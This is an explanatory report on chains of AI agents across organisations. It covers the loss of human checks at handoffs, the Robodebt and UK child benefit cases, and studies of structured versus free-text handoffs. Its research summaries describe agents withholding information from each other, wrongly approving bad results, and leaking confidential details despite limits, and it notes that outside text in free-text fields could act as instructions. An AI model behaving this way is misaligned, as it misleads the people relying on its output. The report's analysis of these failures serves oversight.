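# Chains of AI systems across organisations: error, oversight and accountability when no person reads the data in between

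## What a chain of AI systems across organisations is

A chain of AI systems is a series in which each system works from the output of the one before. It crosses organisations when the systems belong to different companies or public bodies. For decades, companies have exchanged data through computer systems that follow rules a programmer wrote in advance. For example, a supplier's system sends an invoice and the customer's system books it. Increasingly, these systems contain a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read and write documents without needing a special format.

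Many of the systems in such chains are agents. An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it plan, act through tools and react to the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the outcome comes back as new input. By this definition, a program without the loop is not an agent, however capable its model. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary business software, which receives a fully specified request and returns a bounded response. An agent may receive a loosely worded goal and has to work out the steps towards it. Two deliveries of the same table to an organisation may therefore have been produced in different ways.

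A handoff is the point at which one system's output becomes another's input. It can be a message, a call from one program to another, or a file in a shared folder that the second system opens a week later. The content can be free text (ordinary sentences) or structured (named fields in a fixed format that software can check).

### An invented example

A drug approval shows the parts at work. The example is invented. A drug maker wants to sell a new medicine and submits a dossier to the regulator, which makes it the sponsor in regulatory language. The dossier holds 1,000 reported figures. An outside laboratory analyses the blood samples from the trial, and the laboratory's agent extracts the results from the instruments' reports. A contractor's agent sorts these results by patient and treatment group and builds the tables. The drug maker's agent drafts the written summary from the tables.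 At the regulator, an AI system condenses the summary for a human reviewer. (The US Food and Drug Administration already provides its staff with AI tools.)

For example, one of the 1,000 figures is that 12 of 200 patients on the drug had raised liver enzymes. The laboratory has only the separate readings. The contractor's agent produces the figure by applying a cut-off and counting the patients above it. The drug maker's agent puts the figure into a sentence and may add the word "mild". The regulator's system may keep the sentence, shorten it to "liver findings were mild", or drop it.

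The chain has four systems and three handoffs, each between organisations. The regulator's system may well work in a single pass, without the loop that would make it an agent, but it belongs to the chain because it works from what the others produced. The reviewer is the first person the design guarantees will read the data.

### Readable data, data that someone reads, and data that someone can still change

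Even if every file in this chain were in plain English and tidy tables, nobody might look at any of them before the reviewer does. Whether a person could read the data is therefore a separate question from whether anyone does, and from whether anyone could still act on it.

Whether a person could read the data depends on its format. A person could read the contractor's table because it opens in any spreadsheet program. The exception is the latent message, in which one model passes its internal numbers directly to another, so there is no text to read.

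Whether a person actually reads the data depends on working practice. Storing a copy of every handoff makes more data available, but doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. The usual obstacle is time. If checking one figure against its source takes a minute, checking 1,000 takes almost 17 hours, more than two working days. If the schedule allows only an afternoon, most of the figures go unchecked, whatever the written procedure requires.

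Whether a person could still act on the data depends on timing and authority. If an employee of the drug maker finds a wrong count in the liver table the day after submission, she can only ask for a correction, because the regulator already has the dossier. Reid and colleagues treat this as a separate risk, because an organisation that has committed to an action or transferred data across its boundary cannot reverse the step alone and must rely on cooperation, contract disputes or the courts. Conversely, a manager who presses "submit" has the authority to stop the dossier but may not have read any of it.

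Human review, in the sense that matters for safety, means that one person examines the content and has the time, information and authority to change the outcome, all at the same moment. Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow or roll back a staged action, and they warn against arrangements that let people approve but not meaningfully intervene. By this standard, the regulator's reviewer reviews only the condensed summary. She has authority over the approval, but unless she opens the tables, she lacks the information to review the 1,000 figures.

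### Three settings, and what each organisation can see and control

How much review an organisation can arrange depends on who else is in the chain. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote an August 2026 report for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, drawing on the research literature and consultations with practitioners. They present a selection of risks and controls, weighted by current evidence, and do not claim that it is complete. They sort deployments into three settings according to the minimum common rules that bind any two agents dealing with each other.

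Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It sets their goals and permissions, controls the network or file store through which they exchange data, and can log every step. It can test the whole system before using it, and it can stop any part. The drug maker would be in this position if it owned the laboratory and built its own tables. Renting the language model from an AI company does not change the setting, because the report counts the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. Internal divisions can change it, because an "organisation" here is any unit with its own governing authority, down to a single team. Two departments with separate rules may therefore deal with each other much as two companies would.

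In federated governance, several organisations agree to follow shared rules, which they may negotiate among themselves or which a single party, such as a marketplace, may set. The contractual part covers obligations, conditions on how participants configure their agents, liability and how disputes are handled. The technical part includes message formats, identity systems and shared monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both sides work within a common international framework.

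Each organisation in a federation can see and control its own agents, and it can see what its partners' agents send it. It cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of those partner agents, and by default its logs and monitoring cover only its own systems. It also cannot test the whole chain alone. It can take part in joint tests if the agreement provides for them, or it can test against imitations of its partners' agents, but those tests are only as good as its guesses about how the partners built the originals. In the example, the drug maker sees the contractor's tables, but it does not see how the contractor's agent chose the cut-off for "raised", or what the laboratory's agent did with a smudged reading, unless a contract gives it that right.

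Open environments have no common rules to rely on. An organisation may not know who the other agent acts for, what that agent is set up to achieve, or whether the other party is an AI system at all. It controls only its own agents' permissions and whether to engage. The report advises assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. An organisation can restrict its own agent to a narrow task with few possible actions, or look for counterparties that have voluntarily adopted the same standards for identity and reputation. The public infrastructure for the second option is largely immature.

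Real chains will often mix these settings, since the classification applies to each pair of agents. The laboratory and the contractor presumably have a contract, but if it covers prices, deadlines and file formats and doesn't mention agents, it is little help when an agent misreads a result. The regulator can set the terms on which it accepts dossiers without letting the drug maker see how the regulator's AI system condenses them.

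### How common such chains are

There is little direct evidence about such chains. The Gradient Institute report describes the situation in mid-2026, based on consultations that included online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and start-ups that supply agents. Agents were appearing in most industries, but Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between several agents was rare. They had not yet seen organisations intentionally connect agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Agents that did interact mostly did so through shared documents, calendars or codebases, or inside coding products that start helper agents for parts of a task.

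Agents were mainly used in two ways. Internal agents helped employees with programming, research or scheduling, where a person can review the result or, for code, software can test it. Outward-facing agents worked under strict limits, answering customers' questions from a handbook or turning documents submitted from outside into structured information. The laboratory's and the contractor's agents in the example do something close to this document processing, so the individual links of such a chain are already in use, even if the whole chain is not.

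This was a small consultation. The report thanks ten people, gives no counts, and names no drug company or laboratory among the kinds of organisation consulted. Still, two academic papers report similar findings. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports survey data in which 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of its 20 case studies used workflows that people had laid out in advance. For instance, one agent always looked up a patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises that survey as reaching 306 practitioners and finding that 74% of the agents in production depended primarily on human evaluation.

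*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) is more recent and much smaller. It graded twelve companies from 0 to 5 on the most advanced practice each had in production. Seven were at level 1. Four were at level 2, where agents did bounded tasks such as code review, and people or tests checked the output before it went further. The one company at level 3 ran pipelines of several agents in cloud services for clients. In these pipelines, errors could still spread through longer interactions, and people still had to judge whether the output made sense.

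Official statistics have far larger samples but ask a broader question, whether a business uses AI of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics estimates that around 35% of businesses with 10 or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from around 12% in September 2023. Among those with 250 or more employees, the share was 49%. Estimates depend heavily on method. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared an estimate of 18% from the Census Bureau's survey with one of 78% from the Atlanta Fed, which weights firms by the number of people they employ. Weighting alone cannot explain the gap, since the Census Bureau data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* rise only from 18% to 32% when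 weighted the same way.

A chain needs AI on both sides of a boundary between organisations, so the survey figures are useful mainly as a rough bound on how common chains are. If British firms chose their trading partners without regard to AI, both firms would use it in about 12% of pairs of firms with 10 or more employees, and in about 24% of pairs of large firms. Only a fraction of those pairs would use agents, and fewer still would have connected them. Firms that use AI probably trade with each other more than chance would suggest, which would raise these shares. None of the surveys counted chains between organisations, but the pattern so far suggests that few organisations have built one on purpose.

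### How a chain can form unannounced

A chain can also form without anyone building it. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* is based on 3,500 interviews with the person responsible for technology in each business, and it acknowledges that this method gives no insight into shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without telling that person. The business's customers are unlikely to know about these tools either.

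Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may be wrong to believe it governs all the agents in its system. Suppose a company builds an agent to deal with human customers or suppliers. If a customer starts sending requests through an AI browser, or a supplier puts an agent on its side of the exchange, the system then contains an agent that the company does not control and did not test against. The system can now fail in ways that belong to the federated or the open setting. The other side's decision can therefore move an organisation into those settings, although the report elsewhere attributes the move to the organisation's own decisions about deployment.

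Such changes can happen without a project or a purchase. Software suppliers are building agents into everyday office programs, which puts them in front of non-technical staff by default, and consumers can adopt an agent without asking a compliance department. In the example, a laboratory technician might copy results into the contractor's template for years until an agent in her spreadsheet program takes over. The file keeps the same name and columns, and the contractor's agent reads it as before. The data now passes from one AI system to another, but the contractor has no sign of the change.

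Detecting agents is difficult. A company can offer separate entrances for people and agents, but it cannot force an agent to use the right one, and capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines. Declared agents are easier to deal with. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases, and the merchant and both parties' banks can recognise that an agent made the transaction. This works because the payment network passes that information between the parties. The laboratory and the contractor have no such intermediary, so the contractor will learn of the new agent only if it asks or the contract requires the laboratory to tell it.

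## Mapping the chain and the human checks it removes

To find out which handoffs it depends on, including unannounced ones like the laboratory technician's spreadsheet, an organisation can start by mapping the chain. The map should also cover the work that people did before the systems took over, because some of that work caught errors. The mapping has six steps.

1. List every handoff, including shared files.
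2. Name the organisation on each side, since responsibility for an error, and possibly legal liability, may change hands there.
3. Record who used to read the data at that point, what they compared it with and which errors they could catch.
4. Mark the steps that nobody can undo, or that do harm before anyone undoes them.
5. Mark where an outside party may be using an agent without having disclosed it.
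6. Decide for each system whether the task needs an agent at all, or whether a fixed program would do.

Recording who used to read the data is probably the most work, because many checks were never called checks. A medical writer who drafts a summary by hand has to read the tables first, so she notices a total that doesn't add up, even though no written procedure lists this as a check. When an agent takes over the drafting, the check disappears without anyone deciding to remove it. The people who did the job are the best source on such habits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry into a failed debt recovery programme, recommended that the welfare agency consult its frontline staff when designing new programmes, and that the agencies involved document every step of the data matching they carry out together.

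For the last step, if someone can write down the rules of the task in advance, a fixed program will give the same output for the same input every time and is much easier to test. An agent is more useful when the route to the result is unclear, but it is less reliable. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers, losing track of a task in long contexts and sensitivity to small changes in wording among the weaknesses of current language models. They also note that agents do best in programming, where errors surface quickly, and struggle in fields where only a qualified practitioner can verify the result. As a middle course, a fixed program can call a language model once, for the part of the task that involves reading or writing ordinary sentences.

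The table applies the steps to the invented drug approval, as the drug maker might fill it in.

| Handoff | Who used to read the data, and what they could catch | Can anyone undo it? | Possible undisclosed agent | Is an agent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to contractor | A laboratory analyst typed in the results and could catch a smudged or impossible reading | Yes, with a corrected file, until submission | The laboratory's office software | Probably not; a single language model pass if report layouts vary |
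| Contractor to drug maker | A statistician built the tables and could catch a wrong cut-off for "raised" | Yes, until submission | The contractor's subcontractors | No; a fixed program can sort and count |
| Drug maker to regulator | A medical writer drafted the summary and could catch a "mild" that the tables don't support | No; the drug maker can only ask for a correction | The regulator's own tools | Drafting needs a language model, but perhaps not the loop |

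On this reading, none of the three handoffs clearly needs an agent. For the liver count, a program only needs a cut-off that a statistician has approved. However, a fixed program will apply a wrong rule as consistently as a right one, and it can do so on a very large scale if nobody reads the results.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services searched tax records for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the department sent the tax office a file of benefit recipients, and the tax office matched them to its records of their pay and sent the matches back.

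Employers had reported this pay for periods of up to a full financial year, but the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread the annual pay evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared this average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the system inferred that the person had under-reported, and the person had to prove otherwise. The tax records and benefit law used "income" differently, which is an example of semantic divergence (two systems giving the same field different meanings).

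The following figures are invented. A woman earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in the first 13 fortnights, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13, and truthfully declares no income for them. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Her employer has reported A$26,000 for the full year, so the system calculates:

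- average income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- supposed overpayment: 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight
- debt: 13 × 450 = A$5,850

The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Both the annual figure and her declarations are correct, so checking either against its source would find no error. The average is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, called the method "completely flawed" because many recipients do not have stable earnings.

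Before Robodebt, a person would have caught this. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer looked through the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific pay information. In the invented case, the employer's answer would have ended the enquiry.

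Under Robodebt, the department accepted the tax figure as sufficient evidence unless the recipient disproved it, ideally online and without contacting staff. The initial plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which the officers would have needed about 43 years to review at their old pace. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of cases the officers had reviewed in a year.

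In effect, the design gave the officer's job to the recipient, and early evidence suggested this would not work. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Some letters went to addresses people had left years before, and the department left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people online. Other recipients logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was right, without any warning that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

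Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at a total of A$1.73 billion, against more than 400,000 people. The government collected less than it demanded. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, and later cancelled the averaged debts and repaid what it had collected. But it could not undo everything, such as a young man's suicide that the press reported in the first months of the online system.

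The Royal Commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and treated its failure as more than technical. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system met legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission. A map of the handoffs would have shown the missing compliance officer, but it would do little to stop officials from misleading the people who oversee them.

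### The UK child benefit suspensions

The British case involves no such findings. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which generally goes only to people living in the country. In 2024 it piloted a way of finding claimants who had moved abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what happened.

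HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger data and returned 4,262 who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that this didn't prove anything about where they lived. The data record an intention to travel, so they include people who cancelled at the last minute. The pilot also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned.

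Experienced staff therefore checked PAYE, the system through which employers report pay and tax, for signs that claimants were still employed in the UK. This check removed about 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, suspended the payments straight away, and found 61% of these claimants ineligible.

When the first full rollout began in August 2025, the experienced staff were not yet available. HMRC used temporary staff instead and judged the PAYE check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. The government said this was done "to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). Operational, analytical and policy staff had made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. There was no formal risk assessment, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. HMRC did not have to tell the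 Home Office.

The Home Office data had also changed, so that the matching covered absences over the previous five years, compared with 12 months in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before. The longer period made some new errors more likely, such as questioning a claim for a child born after the absence. A partner can therefore change what a file contains without changing its format, and counting the records will not reveal the change.

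By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. In the busiest week it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in the whole pilot. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a mother whose record showed a flight she had never checked in for, because she was in hospital with sepsis. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through Ireland, across the land border, also appeared to still be abroad. At the end of October HMRC stopped opening new enquiries and brought back a simplified PAYE check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. By April 2026, HMRC had found 38% of the claimants ineligible and had cleared 59% through its enquiries or the PAYE check.

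HMRC could have estimated the damage beforehand, because its pilot had already produced the figure needed for the third step of the map. In the pilot, the PAYE check cleared 527 of the 4,183 matches HMRC investigated, or 12.6%. At that rate, dropping the check would expose about 3,000 of 23,794 claimants to a needless suspension. The actual number was higher, perhaps partly because the simplified check was less strict.

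The scheme also achieved part of its purpose. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, and the National Audit Office encourages it to keep trying new methods. In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC again checks PAYE records at the start and gives claimants a month to reply before suspending payments.

### What carries over to language models

Neither scheme used a language model. Robodebt ran on fixed arithmetic, and the British scheme compared two sets of records. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) classifies the British case as an AI incident because the system automatically tracked and flagged people. Even under that broad definition, the British case provides no evidence of how well a language model reads a document.

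The pattern of failure does carry over. In both cases, one public body reused data that another held for a different purpose. A person had previously supplied the missing context by checking another source (the employer or the payroll records), but the agencies removed or postponed that step while increasing the number of cases many times over. A drug maker could make the same mistake with a contractor's tables, whether a language model or a spreadsheet formula had produced them.

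Language models are likely to produce a different pattern of errors. Robodebt made the same mistake in every case of the same kind, so once the government accepted that averaging was wrong, it could identify and cancel the affected debts. A language model may report the liver finding correctly in one summary and omit it from the next because of a small difference in wording. Such errors are harder to find afterwards because no single rule identifies them. But a language model might have understood a claimant's letter explaining that she had been in hospital, which a record-matching program cannot do.

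These cases are also weak evidence of how often removing a human check does harm. They are well documented because they failed badly enough to prompt official inquiries. When an agency dropped a check and nothing went wrong, there was probably no inquiry.

### Oversight of agents in public agencies

A separate question is whether public bodies are organised to notice when a check has disappeared. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) combines a literature review with interviews of six German officials, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal). The interview guide, designed to take about 30 minutes, covered how each agency approves, evaluates and monitors digital projects, and what would have to change for AI agents.

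In the agencies studied, well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it, as in data protection. It usually sat in separate units that could veto a project. Project teams approached these units at specific points, such as when they started a project or used a new kind of data, and the agencies did not generally treat oversight as continuing after approval. Several officials described the relationship as adversarial, and some said they had reduced a project's scope before the compliance unit saw it. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI. Officials had better experiences with mixed teams, in which compliance specialists helped run the project.

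Schmitz and colleagues conclude that approval at fixed moments will not suit agents, which act too often for a separate unit to review every event. They want the departments that use the agents to do much of the oversight, with some central coordination. This would add work for people who, according to the same interviews, already find supervising imperfect tools a burden.

In the British case, the cross-government board that approved HMRC's use of the travel data examined the data sharing, but its remit did not include detailed oversight of what HMRC did with the data afterwards. The approval therefore did not cover the removal of the PAYE check. The board has since introduced an annual check in which agencies must declare such changes.

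Still, six interviews are limited evidence. The participants volunteered from a certificate course on AI that the first author coordinated. Most people on the course did not volunteer, often because of information security or privacy concerns, and those who did were presumably more interested in AI than the average official. Much of what they said about agents described what they expected, not what they had experienced. The study also treats each agency separately and excludes its dealings with private suppliers, so it does not cover the handoffs between organisations that matter most here.

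### Whether a removed check was worth having

Both cases give some support to the objection that the people in these posts also made mistakes, or approved things without reading them. In 2015 Robodebt also ran in a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figure when a recipient didn't reply, so they repeated the averaging error by hand. HMRC says that its staff made every decision to suspend a payment, but they did so without the PAYE records that would have cleared thousands of claimants. The useful part of the old procedure was the second source of information, and a person without access to it added little.

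So having had a person at a handoff does not show that a check existed there. To judge whether the human reading was worthwhile, an organisation would need to know how often the reader changed the data, how often the changes were right, how much time and money the reading took, and whether a later step would have caught the same errors before they did harm. In the British case, a later step did catch many of the errors, but only after families had gone without the money for weeks. Even there, the evidence is incomplete, because the PAYE check may also have cleared some people who really had moved abroad.

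Organisations can collect this evidence with little work while the people who used to read the data are still employed. One way is to run the new system and have a person check a random sample of its output against the sources. Suppose the drug maker's medical writer checks 300 of the 1,000 figures, at a minute each, and finds no errors. After those five hours, the company can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the figures are wrong. Several figures in the dossier could still be wrong, so she should also check each of the few that could decide the approval, such as the liver count.

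The same method can test the human check. If the company plants 20 known errors in a practice dossier and the reviewer finds 15, removing her would take away a real safeguard. If she signs the dossier without finding any, the objection holds for that post, and the company should find out whether she lacks time, sources or training before deciding what to replace her with.

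## Choosing the form in which data crosses between organisations

Once an organisation has mapped its handoffs, it has to agree with each partner on the form the data will take. Ordinary sentences carry context well, but software can check very little in them. Named fields allow many more checks, but they leave out anything their designers didn't plan for. (Latent messages, which no person can read, raise separate problems.)

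### One laboratory result in two forms

In the invented drug approval, suppose the laboratory measures a patient's ALT, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release into the blood. The laboratory's agent could report the result in a sentence:

> Patient 0147's ALT on 3 April was 126 U/L, about three times the upper limit. Some red cells in the sample had burst, which can raise the reading, so we suggest repeating the test before relying on it.

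It could also send the result as named fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| patient_id | 0147 |
| test | ALT |
| value | 126 |
| unit | U/L |
| upper_limit | 40 |
| collected | 2026-04-03 |
| sample_quality | red cells burst |
| result_status | preliminary |
| comment | Repeat suggested |

With the fields, a short program can check that the value is a number, that the unit is on an agreed list and that the date falls within the trial, and can reject any record without a result_status. With the sentence, the contractor needs a language model to extract the number, and the model may drop the second half of the sentence. But the sentence explains why the result is doubtful, which the fields do only because someone thought to add sample_quality before the first file was sent.

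| | Free text | Named fields |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong unnoticed | The next system drops a caveat or misreads a number | A value passes every check but has the wrong meaning |
| What software can verify | Little beyond whether the text arrived | Type, range, unit, completeness, agreement between fields |
| What a person can follow | One result easily, thousands hardly at all | Thousands of rows, if she knows the definitions |
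| What context and uncertainty are lost | Little at first, but later summaries tend to remove it | Anything that has no field |
| Where outside text could act as an instruction | Anywhere in the message | Mainly in fields that accept sentences |

Many real messages combine fixed fields with natural language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a minimal format for messages between agents, with fixed fields for the sender, receiver, message type and time, and leaves the content in natural language. Software can then check who sent a laboratory result and when, but not the result itself. A supplier who promises "structured messages" may mean only this, so it helps to ask which parts of the data have their own fields.

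Strict formats also cause failures, mostly with small models. In *Less Is More* (2026), two large open models filled in a JSON schema (a common way of defining named fields) correctly every time, while small models failed the format check in 35–47% of attempts. *MASLab* (2025) found that when one framework ran on a 14-billion-parameter model, format errors made up 22–57% of its failures, depending on the test. Software detects these failures and can return the record for correction, as in *OneVoice* (2026), where the model gets up to three attempts at repair before the next agent receives the data. However, a model that is told only that a field is invalid may fill in a value that fits the format but is wrong, so the sender should keep the rejected versions.

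### Evidence on structured handoffs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of failures in multi-agent systems, but it provides less evidence about message formats than readers might expect from its headline figures. It collected 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Experts analysed about 150 records by hand and defined 14 kinds of failure. A language model reached 94% accuracy against the experts' labels in a test, then labelled the full collection.

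About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, 32% from misalignment between agents and 24% from poor checking of the result. In the largest part of the misalignment group (13.2% of all failures), agents' actions didn't match their own reasoning, which no message format would fix. Agents withheld important information in 0.85% of all failures, ignored another agent's input in 1.9%, and in 6.8% proceeded on a wrong assumption when they should have asked. These three problems together make up less than a tenth of all failures.

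Cemri and colleagues also doubt that better protocols would be enough, because the errors occurred even between agents in the same framework. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone didn't tell its supervisor the required username format, and the supervisor didn't ask, so the login failed repeatedly. Other changes helped more. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, clearer roles raised task success by 9.4%, and an extra check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%.

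The models in this study, mainly GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by late 2026, and none of the frameworks crossed a boundary between organisations. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same labels to more recent models and finds that wrongly approving a bad result best separates failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. But the paper's overall shares are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, so they can't count as a second measurement. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a different classification. It is based only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for estimating how often communication fails.

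*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested handoffs more directly, with three models in a row. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw the proposal and solved the problem, and a critic reviewed the result. The models answered 673 multiple-choice questions on logic, programming and school-style exam topics. In the simple chains, each model passed on only a one-letter answer. The structured chains validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format.

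Barrak concludes that unstructured chains perform worse than a competent single model and that structured handoffs prevent this. The results support the first claim only for the strongest model. The following table pools the results from the three sets of questions, weighted by size, for chains that used the same model in all three roles.

| Model | Alone | Simple chain | Structured chain |
|---|---|---|---|
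| GPT-4o | 59% | 66% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66% | 80% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 89% | 91% |

GPT-4o and Claude did better in a simple chain than alone. Only Gemini did worse, by less than two percentage points, and the structured chain made up the difference. Simple chains of mixed models often did worse than Gemini alone, but they also contained weaker models.

The larger gains in the last column may not come from the handoff either. On the programming questions, Claude got 46.5% wrong when working alone but 3.9% wrong as the planner in a structured chain. The planner comes first and receives nothing from another model, so its improvement can't come from a handoff, but it might come from a difference in instructions. The structured chains cost about two to three times as much as single models, and the typical waiting time rose from about 2 seconds in light set-ups to 20–25 seconds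 in heavy ones.

A more recent experiment comes closer to the choice an organisation faces. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, fixed their hypotheses and methods before running any model. One model read an invented business request, such as a payment schedule, that contained two mandatory requirements. It handed these on to other models, and the last of them made the decision. The request reached them in free text, in JSON fields, or as a list in which every requirement had an exact quotation from the request and a rule that software could test. For the list, software added a digital signature, which reveals any later change, and tested the final decision against the rules. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, and no attacker, the 48 tasks ended as follows:

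| Handoff | Met both requirements | Broke a requirement | Refused or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| JSON fields | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Signed list with software check | 21 | 7 | 20 |

Fields alone helped in three more tasks, which could easily be chance. The software check prevented most of the bad decisions by refusing to act, but the number of correct decisions stayed the same. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a delay would do. With two other small models, the result went slightly the other way. The fields alone led to one and three bad decisions in 36 tasks, compared with four and six for the signed list. The experiment did not test larger models, which may lose fewer requirements in any format.

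In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another. They counted how many facts survived, and how many of the short phrases that limited those facts, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only". When summaries had to fit into 25 words, the three main models dropped between 25% and 39% of the limiting phrases altogether, but none of the facts. In the laboratory's sentence, the 126 would almost certainly survive, but "before relying on it" might well disappear. The next agent would then have no sign that the figure was in doubt.

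The wording of a limit also matters. When a confidential detail reached the next agent with the advice to "use discretion", GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 35 of 48 cases, compared with two when the wording was "do not disclose". The safest version had a field listing who was allowed to see each fact and led to no disclosures, but people had filled in that field correctly beforehand. When Wang and colleagues reversed the field's content but kept the format valid, GPT-5-mini disclosed the detail in 44 of 48 cases.

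### When a valid field is wrong

A field can be valid and still mislead because of semantic divergence, as "income" did in Robodebt. Thoughtworks' *How data agents fail, and why it's a context problem* describes a health insurance case in which a user asked an agent how often Medicare Advantage members with heart failure returned to hospital within 30 days. Members of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, belong to either Medicare Advantage or Original Medicare. The data came from two systems that named and grouped these plans differently. The agent merged both plans into "Medicare", so its rate included people the user had not asked about. The query was valid and the number passed the first review. A clinical reviewer noticed the mistake only days later. This is a consultancy's anecdote and doesn't show how common such errors are.

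Companies that exchange data may have no shared authority to settle what a field means. *Why AI agents misread data across company boundaries* (Martens, 2026) gives the examples of "Priority" and "Pending", which two companies' systems may define differently. Martens runs a firm that connects companies' software, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his examples are plausible.

The drug approval shows how much harm a difference in definitions can do. Suppose the drug maker wants to compare its new medicine with an older one, and two contractors have each sent a table on 200 patients with a field called liver_adverse_events. The first contractor counts only patients whose ALT rose above three times the upper limit of normal, while the second counts every patient above the upper limit.

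| | New medicine | Older medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients above the upper limit | 31 | 14 |
| Patients above three times the limit | 12 | 2 |
| Value sent as liver_adverse_events | 12 | 14 |

The drug maker's agent compares 12 with 14, which were counted under different definitions, and writes that liver problems were slightly rarer with the new medicine. They were more common under both definitions, at 31 against 14 under one and 12 against 2 under the other. Checking that the two values are whole numbers between 0 and 200 would not reveal the mistake, nor would checking them against their sources, which they match, as the income figures in Robodebt did.

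Dates and units cause simpler versions of the same problem. If the laboratory writes patient 0147's test date as 03/04/2026, a British reader sees 3 April and an American reader sees March 4. If the patient took the first dose on 20 March, the American reading puts the raised ALT before the treatment, and the next system may treat it as an existing condition. A range check would accept either date. Units are often easier to check. Some laboratories report ALT in microkatals per litre, so 126 U/L becomes 2.1. If the unit is lost, a range check should flag 2.1 as too low for a result in U/L.

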